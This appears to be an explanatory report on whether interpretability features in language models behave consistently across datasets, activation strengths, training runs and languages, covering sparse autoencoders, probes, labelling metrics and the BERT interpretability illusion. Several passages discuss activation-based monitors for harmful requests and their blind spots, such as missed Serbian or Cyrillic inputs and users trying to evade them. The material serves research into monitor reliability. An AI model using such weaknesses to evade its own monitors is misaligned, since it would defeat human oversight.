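# Consistency of a feature across inputs as a test of explanations of language models

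## What a consistent feature is and how consistency is measured

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes internally. Researchers who apply it to large language models usually describe a model's internal state in terms of features. A feature is a number inside the model that rises and falls as the model processes text, and that researchers propose as a representation of some concept, such as "false statement" or "harmful request". Safety researchers would like to use features that track harmful requests, because they could flag such requests before the model answers. Whether a feature is suitable for this depends partly on its consistency, meaning whether it responds to the same thing across the varied inputs the model receives in use.

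Suppose a researcher runs a few million words through a model and sorts the passages by how strongly one feature responds to them. The top twenty are all harmful requests, so the researcher labels the feature "harmful request" without testing the label further. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) use this label as their example in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a similar feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. On a prompt asking how to make methamphetamine, they estimated that this feature contributed more than any other to the word "cannot" in the reply.

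The label invites two beliefs about the next input. One is that if the feature responds, the input is a harmful request. The other is that if the input is a harmful request, the feature will respond. The top twenty passages establish neither. They come from the extreme end of the scale, whereas the next response may be a weak one. They also include no harmful request on which the feature stayed silent, since only passages that drew a strong response could get onto the list. (Strongest examples can even mislead about what the feature responds to in the first place.)

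### Activations, directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for the token, often several thousand long. This list is the layer's activation, written $\mathbf{x}$ below. "Activation" can also mean the single number that one neuron or feature takes on a given input.

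A direction is a weighted combination of the numbers in $\mathbf{x}$. Multiplying each entry of $\mathbf{x}$ by its weight in a list $\mathbf{w}$ and adding the results gives one signal, $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}$. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

Researchers who know in advance which concept they want can fit the weights to labelled examples. The result is a probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes for detecting cyber-attack requests, work that informed Google's use of such probes in its Gemini models. The simplest kind averages the signal over the $n$ tokens of a text and flags the text if

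$$\sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j + b\right) > \tau$$

where $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the activation at token $j$, $b$ is a constant offset, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is the threshold for an alarm. The model has computed the activations anyway, so the extra cost is small. A probe can even score every token as the model writes, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) points out, which would let an operator interrupt a harmful answer halfway through. A detector that reads internal signals in this way while the model is in use is a monitor.

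A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no concept in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, and researchers look for meanings only afterwards. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, an encoder first computes a strength for each of $F$ features:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

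Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the encoder's list of weights for feature $i$ and $b_i$ is an offset. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so a feature is either silent or positive; when it is positive, it "fires". A decoder then rebuilds the activation from these strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ contributes, $\mathbf{c}$ is another offset and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following quantity small on average:

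$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each feature in proportion to how strongly it fires, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps the number of features in each reconstruction small. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average fired on any one token. These formulas don't refer to concepts. A person or another language model names an SAE feature after reading the passages on which it fires, and the name is a hypothesis that the training did not test.

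### Superposition

Researchers do this because single neurons often make poor features. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. (A monosemantic feature responds to one.) A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than its layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this happens in small networks trained to compress five properties of the input into two numbers and then recover them. When the properties were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, and at 90 percent it kept all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Superposition is workable when concepts are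 rare because overlapping directions cause most of their errors when their concepts appear together.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three concepts in a plane. Their directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so the product $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j$ of any two is −1/2. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, which makes the reading exact. But if all three concepts are present at equal strength, their directions sum to zero, and no method of reading can distinguish that text from one with none of them.

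The same plane shows why neurons become polysemantic. Its two axes represent two neurons. If the first direction lies along the first axis, the first neuron changes with all three concepts and the second changes with two. Rotating the directions does not help, because two neurons are too few for each of the three concepts to have its own. Real layers have far more room, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues note. However, a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two concepts lie on perpendicular directions, both turned 45 degrees away from the axes, each neuron responds to both concepts without any superposition. Superposition is still a good reason to look for directions instead of neurons.

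### Precision, sensitivity, false-positive rate and AUROC

In a hypothetical example, a researcher tests the "harmful request" feature on 1,000 texts, 100 of which are harmful requests. The feature fires on 80 texts, and 72 of those are harmful requests.

| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Harmless text | 8 | 892 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

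Precision is the share of firings at which the concept is present, here 72 out of 80, or 0.90. It measures how reliably a firing indicates a harmful request. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of relevant inputs on which the feature fires, here 72 out of 100, or 0.72, and it shows how often to expect a firing when a request is harmful. A researcher who reads only the 80 firings can calculate precision but not sensitivity, because the 28 misses are not among them.

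The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the feature flags, here 8 out of 900, or 0.9 percent. Precision is instead a share of the flagged inputs, so when the concept is rare, precision can be low even if the false-positive rate is also low. Suppose that one text in a thousand were a harmful request instead of one in ten, with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. A million texts would then yield 720 correct firings and 8,880 false ones, and precision would drop from 90 percent to 7.5 percent even though the feature had not changed.

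All of these figures depend on a threshold, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score harmful requests lower than harmless texts. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the feature gave only "on" or "off", it would rank 64,224 of them correctly and 224 wrongly and tie on the remaining 25,552, for an AUROC of 0.86.

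Each of these numbers can mislead when read alone. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires on the dogs and the cat. The label "animal" has perfect precision, because the neuron fires only on animals, but a sensitivity of 0.5, because it fires on only three of the six. The label "dog" has perfect sensitivity but a precision of 0.67, because one of the three pictures the neuron fires on is the cat. Precision therefore favours labels that are too broad, and sensitivity favours labels that are too narrow.

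Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 scoring methods by corrupting the concept labels, for instance by deleting half of them at random, and checking whether the score fell. AUROC failed, and the invented table suggests why. Deleting 50 of the 100 "harmful request" labels at random lowers precision to 0.45 on average, but it lowers the on-off AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.84, because the 50 mislabelled texts are a small share of the 950 now without the label. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, passed their tests. In the table, the same deletion lowers it from 0.80 to about 0.55.

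The names of these measures differ between papers and are easy to confuse. Templeton and colleagues call precision "specificity", which in medical statistics means the share of negatives that a test correctly identifies. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so their "recall" is precision as defined above and their "precision" is sensitivity.

Sensitivity is also harder to measure than precision, because researchers have to find relevant inputs without using the feature itself. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to do rigorously at scale. Tian and colleagues have a language model write texts that resemble a feature's known examples, then count how many of the new texts make the feature fire.

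### Five things that "consistent" can mean

To measure consistency across datasets, a researcher labels a feature from its strongest examples in one body of text, such as news reports, and then labels it again using novels or forum posts. If the new examples suggest a different label, the original label described the news reports at least as much as the feature.

A feature is consistent across activation strengths if a weak firing indicates the same thing as a strong one. Templeton and colleagues tested this on four features by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 firings of each on how well the text matched the feature's label, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a clean match). They then compared the grades with the activation strengths. The strongest firings of their Golden Gate Bridge feature were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones were also on references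 to other monuments and similar bridges. A single precision figure hides this difference because it averages over strong and weak firings. A monitor that reacts to every firing may therefore perform much worse than one that reacts only to strong firings.

*Across training runs.* The tests so far keep the feature fixed and change the inputs. Run-to-run stability concerns the procedure that produced the feature. Researchers retrain the SAE on the same data with a different random seed, which can yield different features, and check whether the original feature reappears. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, pair the decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ of two SAEs to match as closely as possible, then average the similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for directions along the same line and 0 for perpendicular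 ones. This score doesn't use text labels, so in principle a feature could be precise and sensitive but never reappear, or reappear in every run but be useless as a detector.

A fixed feature may come to indicate something different depending on the text before it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They fit a "factuality" direction on yes-or-no questions, then apply it to other questions, some general and some about the topic under discussion, at successive points in a conversation. At each point they measure how far the true answers score above the false ones. If this gap is zero, the direction no longer separates true from false answers overall, and if it is negative, the false answers score higher overall.

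To test consistency across domains, researchers usually fit or label a feature in one domain (a subject area or type of situation) and measure it in another. The Golden Gate Bridge feature does well on this test. It fires on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages and even on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Which inputs a feature should fire on depends on its label. Templeton and colleagues found another feature that fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in English prose. That would be inconsistent for a detector of typos, but after further tests they read the feature as a detector of errors in code, which should not fire on prose.

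### What "necessary" and "sufficient" would mean

If one of these kinds of consistency is necessary for representing a concept, every feature that represents the concept has it. A single feature that represents the concept without it would refute this claim. If it is sufficient, every feature that has it represents the concept. This would be refuted by a feature that is consistent for some other reason, such as one that responds to a phrase that happened to appear in every harmful request in the test. Both claims need to be stated separately for each kind of consistency, because the answers may differ.

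Some definitions of "feature" already settle whether a feature must be consistent. Elhage and colleagues, who use the word for the property of the input rather than for the signal, considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the last in mind, though they admitted it was slightly circular. That definition makes reappearing in other large networks trivially necessary, because it is part of what the word means. The first definition counts every signal, so no kind of consistency is necessary. Whether a feature must be consistent is an interesting question only if there is some way to check that it represents a concept without relying on its consistency.

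What the feature is used for also matters. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. A claim near the bottom is that a decoder can read the concept from the activations. A higher one is that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour through the supposed pathway. The lower claim is enough for monitoring harmful requests, provided it holds on inputs nobody has yet collected, including those from users trying to evade the monitor. Explaining why the model refuses requires the higher claim, though possibly for a much narrower range of requests.

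## Apparent meanings that change with the dataset

The worry that a label may describe the dataset more than the feature goes back to work on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to work out what neuron 221 in the model's last layer stands for by reading the sentences that activated it most strongly. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears mean. This suggested that the neuron responds to song titles, or perhaps to questions with that wording. But in a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were about dated events: talks in 2006 about a football stadium, a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940, and a newsletter from the manager of the band Queen in 2010. In a sample of online novels, the top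 sentences described characters pulling a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

All three searches used the same model. Each list has an obvious theme, and someone who saw only one list would have chosen a label with confidence.

### Patterns along random directions

To see whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other samples of Wikipedia and 198,085 sentences from novels. BERT puts a special marker at the start of every sentence, and they used the 768 numbers the last layer computes for this marker as the sentence's activation. For a randomly chosen neuron, they listed the ten sentences with the highest values. They made similar lists for random directions, which weight all 768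 numbers at random, and drew sets of ten sentences at random as a baseline.

Two annotators read each list and noted any property the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the list contained top sentences or randomly drawn ones.

| Ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
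|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron (25 lists) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top for a random direction (33 lists) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Drawn at random (29 lists) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were about equally strong for neurons and random directions. On average, they covered 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 in random draws. The patterns also changed with the corpus. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora, even after the researchers merged patterns with the same meaning.

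The most important result is that random directions showed clear patterns at least as often as neurons did. Nothing in BERT's training singles out a random direction, so there is no reason to think the model stores a concept along it. A random direction is also unlikely to lie close to a real concept's direction by chance, since in 768 dimensions its cosine similarity to any given direction is typically about 0.04. If a clear pattern were good evidence of a learned concept, neurons should therefore have shown patterns more often than random directions. Because they did not, a pattern in a top-ten list is very weak evidence that the direction behind it represents anything.

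With so few lists, the experiment could have missed a difference of 10 or even 20 percentage points between neurons and random directions. But the drop to 14 percent for random draws is too large to be chance, so the annotators were finding real patterns in the sentences. Even a clear, real pattern within one dataset is therefore not sufficient evidence that the model has learned the concept, which is a problem for anyone who labels features in this way.

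### Why the patterns appear

This happens partly because each corpus covers a narrow range of English. A linear classifier given only the activations could identify with high accuracy which of the four corpora a sentence came from. The top sentences for a direction therefore come from a different region of BERT's activation space in each corpus.

To explain why there are patterns at all, Bolukbasi and colleagues point to local semantic coherence, the tendency of sentences with similar activations to have similar meanings. If the top ten sentences for a direction come from one neighbourhood, they will share a theme whatever the direction is. As a check, they compared the distances among the top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of distances overlapped by an average of 0.026 for lists of top sentences with a pattern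 and 0.010 for lists without one. Both figures are low, but the difference is statistically significant.

The annotators contributed too. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 lists, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25.

The illusion persisted when the researchers left out the 1 percent of sentences that lay furthest from the others, and again when they left out 10 percent, which suggests that it did not come only from a few strange sentences topping every list. In the Quora data, though, the most distant 1 percent of questions took 48 percent of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons.

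For some neurons, the original label may still hold if it applies only above a threshold activation. Neuron 221, for example, might be a song neuron that also responds weakly to dates and pockets. But in 38 percent of the comparisons between two corpora, the top-ten activations covered overlapping ranges, so the unrelated sentences activated the neuron about as strongly as those that fit the label.

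### Two clusters and one arrow

An invented two-dimensional example shows how one direction can seem to have two meanings. Suppose that forum questions lie around the point (2, 6) and sentences from novels around (2, −6), and that both groups spread from 1 to 3 along the first axis. A sentence's activation along the direction $\mathbf{w} = (1, 0)$ is its first coordinate. The forum questions with the highest activations happen to be about music, near (3, 6), while the sentences from novels with the highest activations are about pockets, near (3, −6).

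Both kinds of sentence have an activation of 3, although they are 12 units apart. A researcher who searches the forum concludes that the feature represents music, and one who searches the novels concludes that it represents pockets. The coordinate that separates the two groups has no effect on the activation, so the arrow picks out the right-hand edge of whichever group the researcher searches.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global, dataset-level and local concepts. A global concept becomes more common along some direction from any starting point. A dataset-level concept does so only within the region that one corpus occupies. A local concept forms clumps, and there is no direction along which it becomes steadily more common. In the invented example, the share of sentences with each property might look like this:

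| Property | Forum, activation 1 | Forum, 2 | Forum, 3 | Novels, 1 | Novels, 2 | Novels, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a quotation mark (global) | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Is about music (dataset-level) | 5% | 15% | 40% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Is about mathematics (local) | 6% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The label "music" is a fair description of the arrow on the forum but is useless in the novels. "Mathematics" would be a worse label, because a high activation makes mathematics no more likely than a low one. Yet if the ten most extreme points were all in the right-hand clump of mathematics questions, the forum's top-ten list would contain only mathematics questions.

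To estimate how common such trends are in BERT, the researchers used 915 words and punctuation marks as stand-ins for concepts. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences of a corpus into five equal groups by activation and checked whether the count of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Five groups in random order would pass the test 1.7 percent of the time. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30 percent of the neuron–word pairs passed.

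Only 1.9 percent passed in all four corpora, and in some of those the count rose in one corpus and fell in another. About 1.6 percent had the same trend in all four. That is close to the chance rate for a single corpus, but if the trends in the four corpora were unrelated, multiplying the single-corpus rates gives only about 0.06 percent. Shared trends were therefore some 25 times as common as expected by chance. So BERT does have global directions, but they account for a small minority of the trends a researcher would find in any one corpus. The words that most often changed steadily were also mostly grammatical. The quotation mark came first, followed by "can", "is" and "are".

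### Scoring labels only on the strongest activations

Oikarinen and colleagues agree that researchers should check a label on several datasets, but they think the illusion also arose because the BERT researchers looked only at highly activating sentences. This method measures only precision (which Oikarinen and colleagues call "recall"), and only for the strongest activations, so it misses any questions about songs that did not activate neuron 221.

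Two sanity checks corrupt the labels, and a usable score should fall in both. The missing-labels test makes a label too narrow by randomly removing it from half the inputs that have it. The extra-labels test makes it too broad by adding it to randomly chosen inputs until twice as many have it.

Precision cannot pass the second test. In the earlier invented table, the "harmful request" feature fired on 80 texts, 72 of them among the 100 harmful requests. The extra-labels test would also label 100 of the 900 harmless texts as harmful requests, including on average about one of the feature's 8 false firings. Precision would rise from 0.90 to 0.91, even though half of the "harmful request" labels would be wrong. Sensitivity would drop from 0.72 to 0.36, lowering the F1 score from 0.80 to 0.52.

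Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on neurons and probes from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell for more than 90 percent of neurons in every version. The percentages below are for the real models. This report uses its own names where Oikarinen and colleagues use different ones.

| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added | Passed overall |
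|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Sensitivity | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUROC, with the neuron as detector | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
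| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |

Intersection over union is the number of inputs where the concept is present and the neuron fires, divided by the number where at least one of these happens. It always ranks labels in the same order as F1. The area under the precision–recall curve passes when the label is used to predict the neuron's activity. This metric narrowly fails for concepts present in half of all inputs when the neuron is used to detect the concept.

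Most of the failures occur because, when a concept is rare, nearly all inputs lack the concept and don't make the neuron fire, so scores such as accuracy mostly reflect those inputs. Correlation passes on a representative sample but fails when half of the sample consists of the neuron's strongest examples. Templeton and colleagues scored their automatic labels for SAE features with a rank correlation on a sample of this kind, and that version failed as well. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowdsourced ratings to estimate the correlation between label and activation across all inputs.

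Passing is only a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the scores on neurons whose meaning they already knew, mostly in the final layers of classifiers, to see which scores ranked the correct label highest. Correlation did best and cosine similarity came second, but adding a constant to the neuron's activation changes cosine similarity a great deal.

Better scoring would have removed at most part of the BERT illusion. It would probably have exposed labels that describe only the most extreme activations in one corpus, like "mathematics" in the invented example, but it would not have exposed "music". That label fits the whole range of activations on the forum, so it could get a good correlation and a good F1 score there. The forum has almost no sentences about pockets, which could lower those scores. The word counts from BERT support this, because they used the full range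 of activations and most trends still failed to carry over to the other corpora. A researcher needs both better scores and more varied text, because they solve different problems.

Three researchers from the same group later studied the choice of dataset itself. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a label stable if different datasets lead to the same one. Suppose that a researcher compares a set $C$ of candidate labels on $n$ inputs, using accuracy as the score. They show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every measured score $\hat{s}(c)$ is close to its true value $s(c)$:

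$$|\hat{s}(c) - s(c)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, the largest error is 0.023. For precision, $n$ is only the number of firings, so the error for a neuron that fires 100 times can be as large as 0.23. This is a good reason to distrust labels based on ten sentences.

But the "true value" is the value in the population that the inputs came from, and the proof assumes that the inputs are a random sample of it. A million Quora questions would give a very precise estimate of the score on Quora but no information about novels. The same limit applies to Yan and colleagues' proposed method for measuring stability, which resamples the original dataset 100 times, searches for the best label each time and keeps the most frequent labels. Their experiments used images, but if they had applied the method to neuron 221 and Quora, all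 100 searches might have returned "song titles" as the best label.

### Retests on SAE features and newer models

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a paper on detecting answers that go beyond the documents a model was given, comes closest to repeating the BERT comparison on an SAE feature. The researchers labelled one feature using a dataset of such answers, then read its strongest examples in the text used to train the SAE and found that the same label fitted. They also asked GPT-5 to predict from the label how strongly the feature would fire in 24 new cases. The predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.67, though all 24 cases came from the original dataset. Because the comparison covered only one feature, it does not show how often labels still fit when the corpus changes.

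Other researchers mix their sources instead of comparing them. *NeuronScope* (2026) explains neurons in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 using strongly activating examples from both chatbot conversations and web pages. Mixing makes it easier to notice that a neuron has several meanings, but if one source produces higher activations, its sentences can fill the whole list of top examples. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote a particular next word are less prone to the illusion because their top examples came from at least two parts of a varied corpus. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur.

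The result for random directions has a modern counterpart. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting values. One language model labelled each feature from up to 15 of its strongest examples, and another used the label to guess which of 100 texts activated the feature. The guesses were right 88 percent of the time for the restricted SAE and 90 percent for an ordinary one. (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores even for SAEs trained on language models with random weights.)

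This is weaker evidence than the BERT result, because the restricted directions were not really random. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of only 0.8 or more to its starting value, so training could set a perpendicular component of up to 0.6 of its length. Training could also change the encoder, which determines when a feature fires, without restriction. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained only the firing thresholds and the decoder, about 30 percent of the features still scored above 0.7.

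The scoring method may also have been too lenient. Half of the 100 test texts activated the feature, although SAE features usually fire rarely, and overly broad labels are hard to detect in such a sample. Stricter scores can separate trained features from random ones, at least for images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared SAE features of the image model CLIP with annotated concepts, using F1-based scores that were clearly lower for an untrained SAE and for random activations.

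The most careful recent test changes the language of the text while keeping its meaning fixed. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested SAE features of Google's Gemma 3 27B on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. A language model had written the features' labels for a public directory. Serbian is useful because its speakers write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without loss.

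Some of what the features respond to carries over between languages. Averaged over the model's layers, 39 percent of the features that fired on either an English sentence or a Russian paraphrase of it fired on both, compared with 13 percent for unrelated sentences.

Karne then picked features whose labels named a subject and that had fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. These features missed the same sentence in Serbian up to four times as often as they missed an English rewording. That ratio is an upper limit, because every selected feature had already fired on the English original, which is closely related to the rewording. The selection does not favour either Serbian script, but the features missed the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as the Latin one. The two versions are the same sentence letter for letter, so a difference in meaning cannot explain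 this. Karne suggests that the labels describe how a feature behaves in the languages and scripts most common in the model's training.

Neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each corpus. The features in Karne's test more often failed to fire. A monitor built on a "harmful request" feature with that weakness would miss some harmful requests in Serbian.

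## Features with several meanings and features that miss cases

A label such as "harmful request" can misdescribe a feature because the feature may also fire on unrelated texts (low precision) or fail to fire on real harmful requests (low sensitivity). Changing the corpus can expose either problem, as it did for neuron 221 in BERT and for the SAE features that missed Serbian sentences, but both also occur within a single corpus. Unwanted firings are easier to study than missed cases.

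### Weak firings

Templeton and colleagues (2024) graded how well a feature's label matched a passage from 0 to 3, taking into account where in the passage the concept appeared. A 0 meant that the passage was unrelated to the label, and a 3 meant a clean match. A 1 meant that the label was only vaguely related to the passage, or was related to a part far from the token on which the feature fired. A 2 meant that the label was loosely related to that token, or was related to the text around it.

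The grades fell as the firings got weaker for all four features, not only the Golden Gate Bridge one. One feature fired strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes, so its label was "transit infrastructure". It also fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts, which somewhat resemble the strong examples but don't fit the label.

Templeton and colleagues considered several explanations but did not test which was right. An activation's strength may represent how likely the concept is to be present. The feature may fire most strongly on typical examples and weakly on related ideas. The SAE may have failed to separate two features, or overlapping directions may interfere with each other. Or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activation strengths.

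Ignoring weak firings would help in most of these cases. Templeton and colleagues observed that setting small activations to zero can improve precision without adding much reconstruction error, and they were not too concerned about weak firings because the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. But a monitor that ignores weak firings loses some sensitivity. Suppose that, in the earlier invented table, 20 of the 72 correct firings and 7 of the 8 false ones were weak. Ignoring them would raise precision from 0.90 to 0.98 and lower sensitivity from 0.72 to 0.52. Ignoring weak firings can also hide a slightly wrong label without correcting it.

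The four features cannot show how common this pattern is, because Templeton and colleagues chose them for their straightforward labels. The researchers also graded random samples of SAE features and neurons, and the features scored clearly better.

A feature's behaviour changes with how strongly it fires, so its label depends on which firings the labeller reads. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B write labels from 40 short passages per feature and varied how they chose the passages. Labels written from the strongest examples were concise and described those examples accurately, but were narrower than the feature's whole behaviour. Labels written from passages in each tenth of the activation range were sometimes too broad to mean much. Labels written from random passages across a wider range covered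 more varied firings, but sometimes described the strongest ones less well. A feature that responds to different things at different strengths may have no short label that is accurate for all of them.

Some features have no simple description in terms of the text they fire on. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It fires wherever such words are likely to come next, and those places have little else in common. Someone who looked only at its inputs might well call it polysemantic, although its effect on the output is easy to describe.

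### Different meanings at different strengths

A polysemantic neuron might still be useful if each of its meanings had its own range of activations. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, looked for such ranges in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B. They used texts that people had already sorted into categories, such as news stories about world affairs, sport, business or technology, and recorded the activations of neurons in the second-to-last layer. For a given neuron, the activations within one category roughly followed a bell curve. If that curve has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they assigned the category the range

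$$[\mu - 2.5\,\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\,\sigma]$$

which contains about 98.8 percent of a true bell curve.

In an invented example, a neuron's activations have a mean of 2 for sports stories and 6 for business stories, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. They range from −0.5 to 4.5 for sports and from 3.5 to 8.5 for business, so the ranges overlap only between 3.5 and 4.5, where about 6 percent of the stories in each category fall. The neuron responds to both topics, but its activation nearly always shows which one is present.

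Some real neurons come close to this. Neurons 480 and 675 in GPT-2 both ranked among the most active 5 percent for every news topic. The topics had partly separate activation ranges in neuron 480, but in neuron 675 they overlapped completely, so no range could separate them. Haider and colleagues also measured the overlap between every two categories in a dataset. The table gives the share of these comparisons in which the overlap was small or large.

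| Model | Texts | Overlap below 25% | Overlap above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 14 types of encyclopedia article | 86% | 4% |
| BERT | News topics | 52% | 13% |
| BERT | Emotions | 56% | 12% |
| GPT-2 | 14 types of encyclopedia article | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-2 | News topics | 23% | 24% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 types of encyclopedia article | 27% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | News topics | 18% | 28% |
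| Llama 3.2 3B | Emotions | 4% | 42% |

Haider and colleagues describe the overlap as limited. That is fair for BERT but not for Llama, in which two emotions overlapped by more than half in 76 percent of comparisons. One possible reason is that they had fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, but not Llama, to sort texts into these categories. This training would be expected to separate the categories in a model's last layers, so it may partly explain the neat ranges. Safety monitors would more often be used on models that, like Llama here, were not trained on the monitor's categories.

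They also tested whether the ranges affect the model's behavior. To remove one category, they set a neuron's activation to zero only when it fell within that category's range, and compared this with setting the neuron to zero on every text. With half of GPT-2's neurons treated this way, using ranges lowered accuracy on the target news topic by 85 percentage points and on the other topics by 6. Zeroing whole neurons lowered accuracy on the target by 87 points and on the other topics by 16, so ranges were more selective. In Llama, though, removing one news topic by range still lowered accuracy on the others by 48 points, compared with 66 for whole neurons.

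A monitor would have a further difficulty because harmful requests are much rarer than harmless ones, whereas these datasets divide texts into a few categories that are often about equally common. In the invented example, an activation of 4.2 favours business over sport by about two to one if the two kinds of story are equally common, but it favours sport by about 45 to one if sports stories are 100 times as common. Even a small overlap could therefore fill the range of activations typical of harmful requests with harmless texts.

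### Several labels for one feature

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, separate a feature's meanings by content instead of strength. Their method, PRISM, has three steps:

1. Collect about 1,000 passages from the 1 percent of web texts with the highest average activation, spread evenly over that 1 percent so that the very strongest do not crowd out the rest.
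2. Convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sort the passages into five clusters.
3. Show a language model the 20 most strongly activating passages in each cluster and have it write a label for the cluster.

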